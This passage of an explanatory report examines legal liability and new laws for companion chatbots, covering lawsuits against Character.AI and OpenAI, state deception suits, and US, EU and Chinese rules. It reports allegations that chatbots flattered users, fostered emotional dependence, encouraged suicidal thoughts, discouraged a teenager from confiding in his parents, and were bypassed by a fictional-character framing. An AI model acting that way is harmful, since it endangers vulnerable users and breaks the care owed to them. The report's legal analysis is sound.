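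Thompson didn't accept that the common excuse "If I didn't build it, someone else would" clears an official of responsibility. The claim is sometimes true, and an engineer who stays may make the product safer than a replacement would. That is a reason to stay and work on safety, but it doesn't justify writing a goodbye message intended to make a lonely person feel guilty.

### What regulators owed the public

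Regulators' responsibility also depends on what they could foresee and what they had the power to do. In 2022, few could have been expected to write detailed rules for products that had barely reached the public. After Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika in February 2023, other regulators had a clear warning, and they could have started asking companies for information without new laws.

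The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) waited until September 2025 to order seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. The inquiry gathers facts and doesn't itself punish anyone. In a March 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), senators supported the inquiry but urged the FTC to use its full authority against companies that engage in unfair or deceptive practices. They were particularly concerned that sellers of AI toys claimed educational benefits without evidence.

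American toy regulation shows what earlier action might have looked like. Children's toys may not contain more than 100 parts per million of lead, and in the first half of 2025 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 498 notices of violations for toys, as Murray and colleagues report. The commission had no comparable standard for what a toy might say to a three-year-old. Conversation is harder to measure than lead, but PIRG's testers found serious faults by asking four toys a list of questions.

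The EU made more effort to divide duties between companies in advance. Under the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing. This would help when the original system has a defect that the new provider couldn't detect on its own. But the original provider doesn't have this duty if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and the article doesn't cover chatbots outside the high-risk category.

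CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) says that lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028 and the EU's AI Office is still working on guidelines for dividing responsibility along the AI supply chain. These delays don't excuse a company that already knows about a danger, but they leave small firms with less guidance on what to check before building on someone else's model.

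## What the lawsuits have and have not established

No court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, checked federal dockets and attorneys general's websites and found no such ruling up to 25 October 2026. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. Some families have settled with Character.AI, and judges have let some cases go ahead, but those settlements and rulings don't establish whether the allegations are true.

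| Case | Main allegation | What a court has decided | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A defective app caused a 14-year-old's death | Most of the claims could go ahead | Settled, and closed for good in October 2026 |
| Other families v. Character Technologies | The chatbots harmed children | Nothing on the merits | Most settled |
| Raine and related California cases v. OpenAI | ChatGPT encouraged suicide or delusions | One judge should handle the cases together | Pending |
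| Federal case over a murder-suicide v. OpenAI | ChatGPT fed a man's delusions before he became violent | It may run alongside a similar state case | Pending |
| Florida and eight other states v. OpenAI | OpenAI misled the public about safety | Nothing by late October 2026 | Pending |

### What a plaintiff must prove

A family that sues a company over a death usually has to prove that the company owed the person a duty of care, that it breached this duty or sold a defective product, that the breach or defect caused the death, and that the family suffered a loss. The loss is rarely in doubt in these cases.

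Whether the company had a duty depends largely on what it could foresee. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is weaker when the user is the person in danger and has told ChatGPT about it.

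Plaintiffs usually claim both negligence, which depends on how much care the company took, and strict product liability, which depends only on whether the product was defective. California has two tests for a design defect. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that Adam Raine's parents rely on this test. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

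The consumer-expectation test is awkward to apply to lifelike chatbots, which hardly existed before 2022, because people may not have settled expectations of them. The risk-benefit test fits better because it would let a jury ask whether a less flattering or less clingy chatbot would have helped users just as much.

Causation is usually the hardest part. The plaintiff has to show that the product more likely than not contributed substantially to the death. Statistics can help, but they set a high bar. If RR is the risk of suicide among users divided by the risk the same people would have had without the chatbot, then the share of users' suicides that the chatbot caused is

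(RR − 1) ÷ RR

Suppose a chatbot raised the risk of suicide by half, so that RR is 1.5. It would have caused a third of the suicides among its users, so the chance that it caused any particular one would be a third. Every family relying on statistics alone would therefore lose, even if the chatbot had caused many deaths. RR has to be above 2 before the odds favour the plaintiff, and nobody has measured it for any chatbot. Chat logs matter so much because they may show how a chatbot affected a particular person.

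A family could win a negligence or strict liability claim without proving that a company was reckless or even knew of any danger. A claim for punitive damages comes closest to alleging recklessness. In California, such damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

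Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024, eight months after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died. Her complaint alleges that he began using Character.AI at 14, mostly to talk to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and became addicted within a couple of months. One character asked him to stay faithful and not take an interest in other women. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a single day without it. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media for his problems.

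In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on whether *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) could continue. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. Her order therefore repeats many of Garcia's allegations without finding that any of them are true.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was not a product. Futurism explains that technology companies generally prefer to call what they sell a service because product liability doesn't apply to services. In a passage Moen quotes, Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims were about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of possible defects included the alleged lack of age verification and of tools for reporting problems.

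The distinction between design and expression is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder with emotional dependence. When a character tells a boy to be faithful, the sentence expresses something, but the company designed the system that produced it and could have made such sentences less likely. In the part of the order about Google, Conway accepted the model's humanlike nature as an alleged defect. She did not have to decide how much of a chatbot's warmth is design and how much is expression.

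#### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the whole case. It cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, and its lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference," Courthouse News reported.

Conway agreed with part of this. A chatbot has no rights of its own, but users may have a right to receive what it writes, and the company could assert that right for them. She relied on Supreme Court cases that let sellers defend their customers' rights, including one in which a beer vendor challenged a ban on selling weak beer to young men.

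However, Conway was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared chatbots to characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which courts have protected. Conway wanted to know how they were similar. Courts protect video games because games communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music, and the defendants had not explained why the words a language model strings together also communicate ideas.

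Free-speech advocates objected to the decision. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called it unfortunate. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) asked the court to allow an immediate appeal, which defendants can't normally get after losing a motion to dismiss. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that early rulings on a new technology influence later ones, and that leaving the question open would discourage people from speaking.

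There is a good case that at least some chatbot output deserves protection as speech. If a state banned chatbots from criticising the governor, readers would lose access to political ideas, whether or not a person had written each sentence. But calling the output speech would not automatically defeat a case like Garcia's. Courts let people sue over some harmful speech, such as defamation, and a claim about age checks or notifications doesn't depend on what a character wrote. The older cases are also an imperfect guide, because a song or novel can't adapt to its audience as a chatbot can.

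#### Google and the founders

Google said it had not made or distributed the app, and had only invested in the company and sold it services. Conway let two claims against Google continue.

The first was that Google had supplied a component of a defective product. She wrote that it would not be enough that Character Technologies had used technology like LaMDA that Google had already made public. But Garcia also alleged that the founders had built the underlying model at Google, and that the app could not have existed without specialised computing services Google then provided.

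The second was that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing by Character Technologies. This requires actual knowledge, so proving that Google was reckless in not knowing would not have been enough. Conway found it sufficient to allege that Google's own researchers had studied the dangers of its models, including the danger that people would read too much meaning into the output. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a law professor's post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the court could not yet consider anything Google did about those concerns after 2021.

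The inference seems generous to Garcia, because such general warnings are weak evidence that Google knew another company's later app was defective. Evidence exchanged before a trial might have shown whether Google knew, but the case ended too early.

Conway also did not decide whether the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, were personally liable. They argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia replied that they had controlled Character Technologies so completely that the court should treat them and the company as one. Conway gave her time to gather evidence on this and let the founders renew their objection afterwards.

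The judge dismissed one claim entirely, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Florida allows that claim for reckless as well as intentional conduct, so it was closer to a charge of recklessness than the surviving negligence and product claims. Its dismissal doesn't clear the company of recklessness, because conduct can be reckless without being legally outrageous.

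### What the settlement decided

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed on a settlement in principle. Garcia's side dismissed the case "with prejudice" on 15 October, so they can't bring the same claims again. The terms of the Garcia settlement are not on the docket. Moen reports that the agreement with a New York family was part of a "global settlement" with many claimants. A California probate court approved the global settlement in July, and a referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October. In Texas, two parents and the defendants jointly ended another case ten days later.

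It is tempting to treat a settlement as a confession, but an innocent company can have good reasons to settle. Suppose that a company thinks it has a 30% chance of losing $40 million at trial and would spend $5 million on lawyers either way. It expects to lose

0.3 × $40 million + $5 million = $17 million

so it would be better off paying anything less than that, even though it expects to win. It would also avoid showing a jury its internal messages. A family may prefer certain money now to years of testimony about a dead child.

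Settlements also make the lack of verdicts weaker evidence in the companies' favor. Defendants have the most reason to settle cases they are likely to lose, so the plaintiffs' strongest cases may never reach a jury.

### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, the day after the referee's approvals. It blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself, and Character Technologies plans a sale.

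Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts Character.AI's debts at more than $50 million and describes Disney's $20 million offer as the baseline bid in an auction. But CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* says Disney has agreed to pay that amount for a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property. If CBS News is right, someone else could still buy the app and its users' accounts.

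A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with claims must submit them to the bankruptcy court by a deadline, although another court normally decides disputed claims over injury and death. Unless the company has insurance for such claims, injured people usually share whatever is left after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. Each dollar of their claims is then worth

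(assets − secured debts and costs) ÷ all unsecured claims

As a rough illustration, suppose the sale raises $20 million, $5 million goes to secured debts and costs, and other creditors are owed $50 million. Those other creditors would get 30 cents on the dollar. If people with new injury claims then won another $25 million, they and the other creditors would all get 20 cents.

Families who have already settled may be better off. If Google or an insurer paid them, the bankruptcy might not affect them. If Character Technologies still owes them money, they may have to wait with its other creditors. A bankruptcy court can also sometimes take back payments that a company made in the 90 days before it filed.

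People whose harm comes to light later could be in a worse position. A buyer often acquires a bankrupt company's assets free of most old claims, so a user harmed in 2024 might find that the old company has no money and the new owner owes nothing. Google and the founders have the most money, and the pause on lawsuits doesn't normally protect them, but their legal responsibility is the least clear because the settlement left open whether they could be liable.

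Two days after the bankruptcy, the state attorneys general filed a notice asking that any sale address child safety, age checks and privacy, Bot Mutiny reports. They have not formally objected to a sale. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that they were particularly concerned about users' data. The company's assets may include romantic conversations with millions of people, some of them children, and a buyer could use these to train a more engaging companion.

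### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and unfair competition.

The Raines allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as a confidant and therapist. They say it encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from talking to his parents. They also say OpenAI's software repeatedly flagged his messages while the conversations continued. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their argument that the company already blocked requests for copyrighted material and could have stopped conversations about self-harm too.

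#### OpenAI's answer on causation

In November 2025 OpenAI replied that Adam's death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. OpenAI said he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, that he had looked for information elsewhere, and that people around him had ignored his requests for help. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis lines and trusted people more than 100 times.

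Adam Raine's history matters because his parents have to show that ChatGPT made a difference, but they don't have to show that it was the only cause of his death. A company that makes a suicidal boy's situation worse can still be responsible even if a less vulnerable boy would have been unharmed.

Both sides can use the 100 referrals. They show that one of OpenAI's safeguards worked many times, and a jury might reasonably conclude that no warning would have helped. They also make it difficult for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger, since ChatGPT kept responding to it. A jury would want to know what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals, because they would count for less if it had also encouraged the user towards the same danger.

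OpenAI says that the complaint quotes the chats selectively. Its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the company filed the transcripts under seal to protect Adam's privacy. OpenAI added in December that the family wanted to keep only part of them secret. A jury could weigh the referrals against everything else ChatGPT wrote, but outsiders can't, because they have only the excerpts each side chose.

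#### Did Adam misuse ChatGPT?

OpenAI also blames the harm on Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, TechSpot reports. In its terms, OpenAI prohibited users from asking for advice about suicide or self-harm and told them not to rely on ChatGPT's answers as their only source of truth. OpenAI says Adam got round its warnings by claiming to be writing about a character.

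The misuse defence is weaker than the one on causation. Misuse generally defeats a product claim only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI says it had trained ChatGPT since early 2023 to respond to suicidal users, so it evidently expected some users to bring up suicide despite the terms. It could also expect teenagers to invent excuses. It is also strange to enforce a rule against discussing suicide on a suicidal person, because doing so punishes the people the crisis referrals are meant to help.

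The misuse argument could still reduce what OpenAI has to pay. California juries can divide fault, so if a jury awarded $10 million and put 20% of the fault on Adam, OpenAI would owe at most $8 million. The jury could also assign some fault to other people.

### The coordinated California cases

*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a 3 February order by Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court, grouped the Raines' suit with eleven others under the name JCCP 5431. Each case remains separate, but one judge handles the questions they share, and lawyers don't have to question the same OpenAI engineer again for each case. OpenAI supported the plan and the Raines opposed it. Murphy also paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over, which made OpenAI's separate request for a pause unnecessary.

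The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts five deaths among the eight cases that the plaintiffs first asked to combine. The people who died were aged 16 to 48, and only two were minors, so the plaintiffs can't rely only on arguments about protecting children.

In their petition, the plaintiffs treat emotional dependence as a harm in itself. They allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to foster it through memory of intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, constant availability and attempts to prolong conversations. Experiments support the complaint about sycophancy better than the one about memory, which made little difference to attachment in trials lasting days or weeks. OpenAI can use those trials in its defence, though they tested ordinary adults, not people who were already suicidal.

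Judge Ethan Schulman later took charge of the proceeding. In August 2026 he approved four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The article also lists Microsoft as a defendant. The court does not seem to have set a trial date by early December. None of these rulings decides whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused anyone's death.

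Four more people or families sued in San Francisco on 14 October, including the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Their lawyers expect these suits to be added to the existing cases. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge has let a case over a murder-suicide go ahead while a similar one continues in state court. The judge ruled on whether the two cases overlapped too much, not on what ChatGPT did.

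The plaintiffs can take some encouragement from suits against social media companies. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that state courts in New Mexico and California delivered verdicts in March 2026 holding prominent companies liable for harm to minors. But chatbots raise a harder speech question in one respect, because the company's own system produces the disputed words, whereas users write most of what appears on social media.

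### Why the states allege deception

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by answering the company's web page about parental controls with the words "Not so." On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also filed suits, each in its own courts. These eight states share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages of text, so judges in nine states may have to consider many of the same claims.

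According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge in the eight October suits is that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were harmful. The states object in particular to what it told parents, the ages it gave as suitable for its app (12 and 13), and safeguards that users can easily bypass. They also accuse the company of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to make people dependent.

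To win a deception claim, a state generally has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It does not have to show that the deception caused a death. If a firm advertises a child's car seat as crash-tested when nobody has tested it, the state can sue before any child is hurt.

This avoids the statistical problem that individual families face. Florida doesn't need to prove that ChatGPT more likely than not caused a particular suicide, or rule out a teenager's earlier depression as the cause. It can also use internal documents to show that OpenAI knew of dangers it did not mention to parents. The speech defence is weaker here too, because the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, and OpenAI itself made the statements about safety.

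The claims about dependence will be harder to prove than those about age ratings. A court can compare an age rating with the results of tests on the app. But to decide whether OpenAI imitated emotion to manipulate people, it would need evidence of what the designers intended or how the feature affected users, which raises much of the same difficulty in proving causation.

OpenAI can argue that a general word such as "trustworthy" is too vague to count as a factual promise. It also published warnings, including the one about emotional reliance in August 2024 and its admission a year later that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Those warnings help it most against the charge that it hid the dangers. They help less if parents saw only a reassuring page about parental controls, since very few parents read a language model's technical report before letting a child use it.

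OpenAI set out its general position in November 2025, before any of these states sued. It said it had safeguards to help people, "especially teens", when conversations became sensitive, and was still improving them with advice from mental health experts. The states' suits use statements of this kind as evidence. OpenAI has a good defence if the safeguards worked about as well as it told parents they did, even if some children came to harm. Otherwise, it could lose without proof that anyone died as a result.

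A state that wins can ask for penalties and an order that changes how the company behaves. Florida's consumer law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so a court that counted 20,000 misled parents as separate violations could impose up to $200 million. That money would not compensate the Raines or any other family for a death, and to win compensation they would still have to prove what caused it.

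## What new laws require, and of whom

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, no American state had a law written for companion chatbots. By September 2026, twelve had one, and China and the European Union had rules of their own. The American laws protect children far more than adults, and nearly all impose their duties on the company that offers the chatbot to the public.

| Law and starting date | Who must comply | Main duty | Who enforces it |
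|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (January 2026) | Company offering the chatbot | Suicide protocol, AI notices, break reminders for minors | Anyone a violation injures |
| Connecticut SB 5 (January 2027) | Company offering the chatbot, but not most model suppliers | Suicide protocol, AI notices, preventive measures for minors | Attorney general |
| New York S9051B (January 2027) | Company offering the chatbot | Age checks, and none of twelve features for minors | Attorney general |
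| California SB 1119 (mostly July 2027) | Company offering the chatbot | Child-risk assessments, audits, limits for minors | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |
| EU AI Act (ban on manipulation February 2025, disclosure August 2026) | Provider for disclosure, provider or deployer for the ban | Tell people they are talking to AI, and don't harm them by manipulation | Mainly national authorities |
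| EU Product Liability Directive (products sold after 9 December 2026) | Manufacturers, including makers of components | Compensate people whom a defective product injures | Injured people, through the courts |
| China's rules on humanlike AI (July 2026) | Company providing the service | Limit dependence and step in during a crisis (as drafted in 2025) | Internet regulator and other agencies |

### California's right to sue

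California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a company to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services. The company must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must give this notice regardless, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. The word "knows" weakens these duties, because a company that never checks ages may know that very few of its users are minors.

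Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Being able to recover fees makes it easier to find a lawyer for a small claim. A man who became dependent on a companion app would have to show that the company broke one of the law's specific rules and that this injured him. Proving that he was dependent would not be enough, because no rule in the law forbids a company to foster dependence.

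At the same time, California barred AI developers and users from escaping liability in civil suits by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (AB 316, listed in O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI*, 2025). The "responsibility gap" that Matthias described is therefore not a defence in a Californian court, although the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

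### What the twelve state laws share

All twelve state companion chatbot laws reviewed in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) require some notice that the chatbot is AI and a protocol for suicidal users. All except those of New York and Rhode Island also set duties towards minors, and New York has since added them. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine start in 2027. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists fifteen states because it also counts other kinds of chatbot law in Maine, New Hampshire and Utah.

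Oregon's law requires more than most when a user is in crisis. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has given a referral, the company must follow clinical best practice in deciding what to do next. Connecticut has a similar rule. In a case like Adam Raine's, a company that repeated the same hotline number a hundred times would comply with a law that requires only a referral, but probably not with Oregon's.

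### Connecticut and the "capable of" test

Tobey and colleagues describe Connecticut as the exception among the twelve. They say it forbids a company to offer minors a companion that the company could reasonably foresee "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quoted that wording in early May. Hunton's *Connecticut signs comprehensive AI bill into law* (2026) dates the law to 27 May, and the enacted text has a different test. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) lets a company serve minors if it has taken preventive measures "that meet or exceed industry standards".

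California also nearly adopted a "capable of" test. AB 1064 would have kept children from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of specified harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because it might have amounted to a ban on children's use of conversational chatbots, according to DLA Piper (2025).

Newsom had a point, because no current language model could pass a strict version of the test. If a chatbot gave a forbidden answer once in 10 million replies and children received 50 million replies a day, it would give about five forbidden answers a day, so it would count as capable of them. Connecticut's final version instead depends on what the company did to prevent harm. Its weakness is that the industry's standards may be poor. In April 2025, OpenAI had no test for emotional reliance in its launch process, yet it might have complied with a law that compared it only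 with similar competitors.

Connecticut also requires measures to stop chatbots from fostering "inappropriate emotional dependence" in minors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that the law doesn't define this phrase. To comply, a company would need to look at how minors use its chatbot over time, because one conversation seldom shows dependence.

### California's risk assessments and audits

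Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and that OpenAI supported it.

The full text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) comes close to requiring the testing before release that critics have wanted since 2023. From July 2027, a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified version. It must document how it tested for each kind of harm, explain why if it relied only on public benchmarks, and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds.

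The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from behaving towards children in fourteen ways, including claiming to feel emotion, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and flattering the child excessively. By default, a child can chat for at most an hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and push notifications and most memory of earlier conversations are off. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. If a child seems in imminent danger of suicide, the company must either alert a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line.

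If this law had applied in April 2025, OpenAI would probably have had to test its flattering ChatGPT update for excessive praise before release. But the company would have written the test itself, and it could have argued that the update was too small to count as a substantial modification.

Independent audits are meant to deal with the first of these problems, but existing products don't need one until 2029, and companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. OpenAI is far above that threshold, while a company the size of Character Technologies is almost certainly below it. Auditors will therefore start with general-purpose assistants and may not reach many companion apps, whose users tend to form closer bonds, until then. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit.

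An earlier draft would have imposed a general duty not to expose minors to an "unreasonable risk" of harm and let harmed children seek punitive damages (CalMatters, 2026), but legislators dropped both provisions. Under the final law, a prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, so a violation affecting 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million or $150 million. The law sets no separate penalty for recklessness, which falls between negligence and intent. A harmed child can sue for actual damages, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

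SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties to minors. Those duties seem to end in January 2027, when new California laws normally take effect, and their replacements start that July, which would leave a gap unless another statute covers those months.

### New York's twelve prohibited features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026, as Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports. The version that passed the legislature, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), prohibits companies from giving minors a chatbot that does any of the following:

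- suggests that it is human, alive or has human emotions
- claims a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- offers personal opinions or emotional appeals
- flatters the user
- asks unprompted questions about the user's feelings
- uses personal or health information from a previous session or from more than twelve hours earlier
- deceives minors about being a machine
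- simulates companionship in other ways that the attorney general specifies
- promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse
- encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help
- puts engagement ahead of its safety rules
- produces sexually explicit material

A company must verify that a user is an adult before offering these features. Adults who refuse the check, perhaps for the privacy reasons that opponents cite, will therefore get the children's version. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports that companies must offer at least one way to verify age that doesn't depend solely on government ID. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

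The list is broad enough to catch harmless behaviour. A maths tutor that remembers a pupil's dyslexia from last week may be using personal information from an earlier session. "I think your second step is wrong" could count as a personal opinion. Gluck told Levy that vague terms leave it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier draft covered tutoring, language-learning and coding tools. The version that passed exempts research and technical tools, but only if they can't respond on other topics.

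The evidence supports limits on flattery and emotional appeals better than limits on chatbot memory. Memory had little effect on attachment in short trials, yet both New York and California restrict it for minors. Those trials tested adults, so the legislators may still be right about children, but they acted without enough evidence to know.

### Companion apps or every chatbot?

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. People use ChatGPT for much more than that, so it seems to be covered, and LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* gives it as an example. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*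 describes the coverage of general-purpose products as less certain, because a court may have to decide what counts as a sustained relationship. The same uncertainty applies to SB 1119, which uses the same definition.

New York's S9051B has the widest scope of these laws. It covers any generative AI system that people can talk to and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, even if no one would call it a companion. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska also use broad definitions, based on simulating human conversation. Connecticut's definition is narrower because it requires that the chatbot be able to sustain a relationship, but an assistant that remembers earlier chats probably qualifies.

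The scope of these laws matters because many people come to confide in a chatbot they started using for something else. A law that covered only products sold as friends would not protect these people, and ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, has far more users than Character.AI. But a broader law may make a homework helper worse by applying rules written for romantic companions.

### Congress and the fight over state laws

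By August 2026, according to Gluck and Fryc, the House of Representatives had passed the KIDS Act, which would require a reminder every three hours that a chatbot is not human. Senate committees had approved two other chatbot bills. At the end of October, Levy still described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI".

President Trump has tried to restrain the states. In an executive order of December 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The order itself can't overturn a state law; only a court or Congress could do that. Trump also told the officials drafting the federal law to exempt child-safety laws. That exemption would protect most of what New York and California enacted in 2026, but perhaps not the parts of SB 243 that cover adults.

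If Congress overrode state laws and required only the KIDS Act's reminder, minors in Connecticut would lose protection, because that state requires hourly reminders for them. Such a law would also go against legislators of both parties. Democrats introduced 53% of the chatbot bills counted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), and Republicans introduced 46%.

### Europe's rules on disclosure, manipulation and defects

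Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. The duty applies to both ChatGPT and Replika. Legislators amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its high-risk rules (Orrick, *AI Law Center*, 2026), but the disclosure duty took effect that August (Mills, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, 2026).

The Act's ban on manipulation is potentially much stronger. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The distortion must impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that pleads with a user not to leave may easily meet the first conditions, but an extra minute of chat is not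 significant harm, so a regulator would have to show that many such minutes added up to it.

Teo and colleagues argue that the Act is poorly suited to these harms because they develop gradually, within a relationship, and often without anyone intending them. A second prohibition, on systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, has the same problem. It may not cover a lonely man with a good job, or someone who became vulnerable only through months of conversation.

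The revised Product Liability Directive could help injured people more. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, a point disputed in the Garcia case. Compensation covers physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health, so emotional dependence alone might not qualify, but depression caused by it could. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a defect caused the harm once the claimant has shown that this is likely. However, the directive doesn't treat information as a product, so companies may argue, as Character Technologies did, that a chatbot's words are content and not design.

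### Italy's fine and China's rules on dependence

The best-known European penalty against a companion app came under an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In spring 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, Replika's maker, €5 million, more than two years after first acting against the company. According to Mills, the authority objected to inadequate age checks, a lack of transparency and an insufficient legal basis for processing users' data. These faults put children at risk, but the fine did not establish that Replika had made anyone dependent.

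China has tried to regulate dependence more directly. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules that would bar providers from designing chatbots to replace social interaction or induce dependence. Providers would also have to estimate how dependent each user was, interrupt anyone who had chatted for two hours without a break, and have a human take over if a user threatened suicide. National rules took effect on 15 July 2026.

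The draft addressed emotional dependence more directly than SB 243 does, but a company can estimate someone's dependence only by analysing their intimate conversations. Such a law can also hurt the people it is meant to protect, such as the Chinese users who lost their chatbot companions.

### Do notices reduce attachment?

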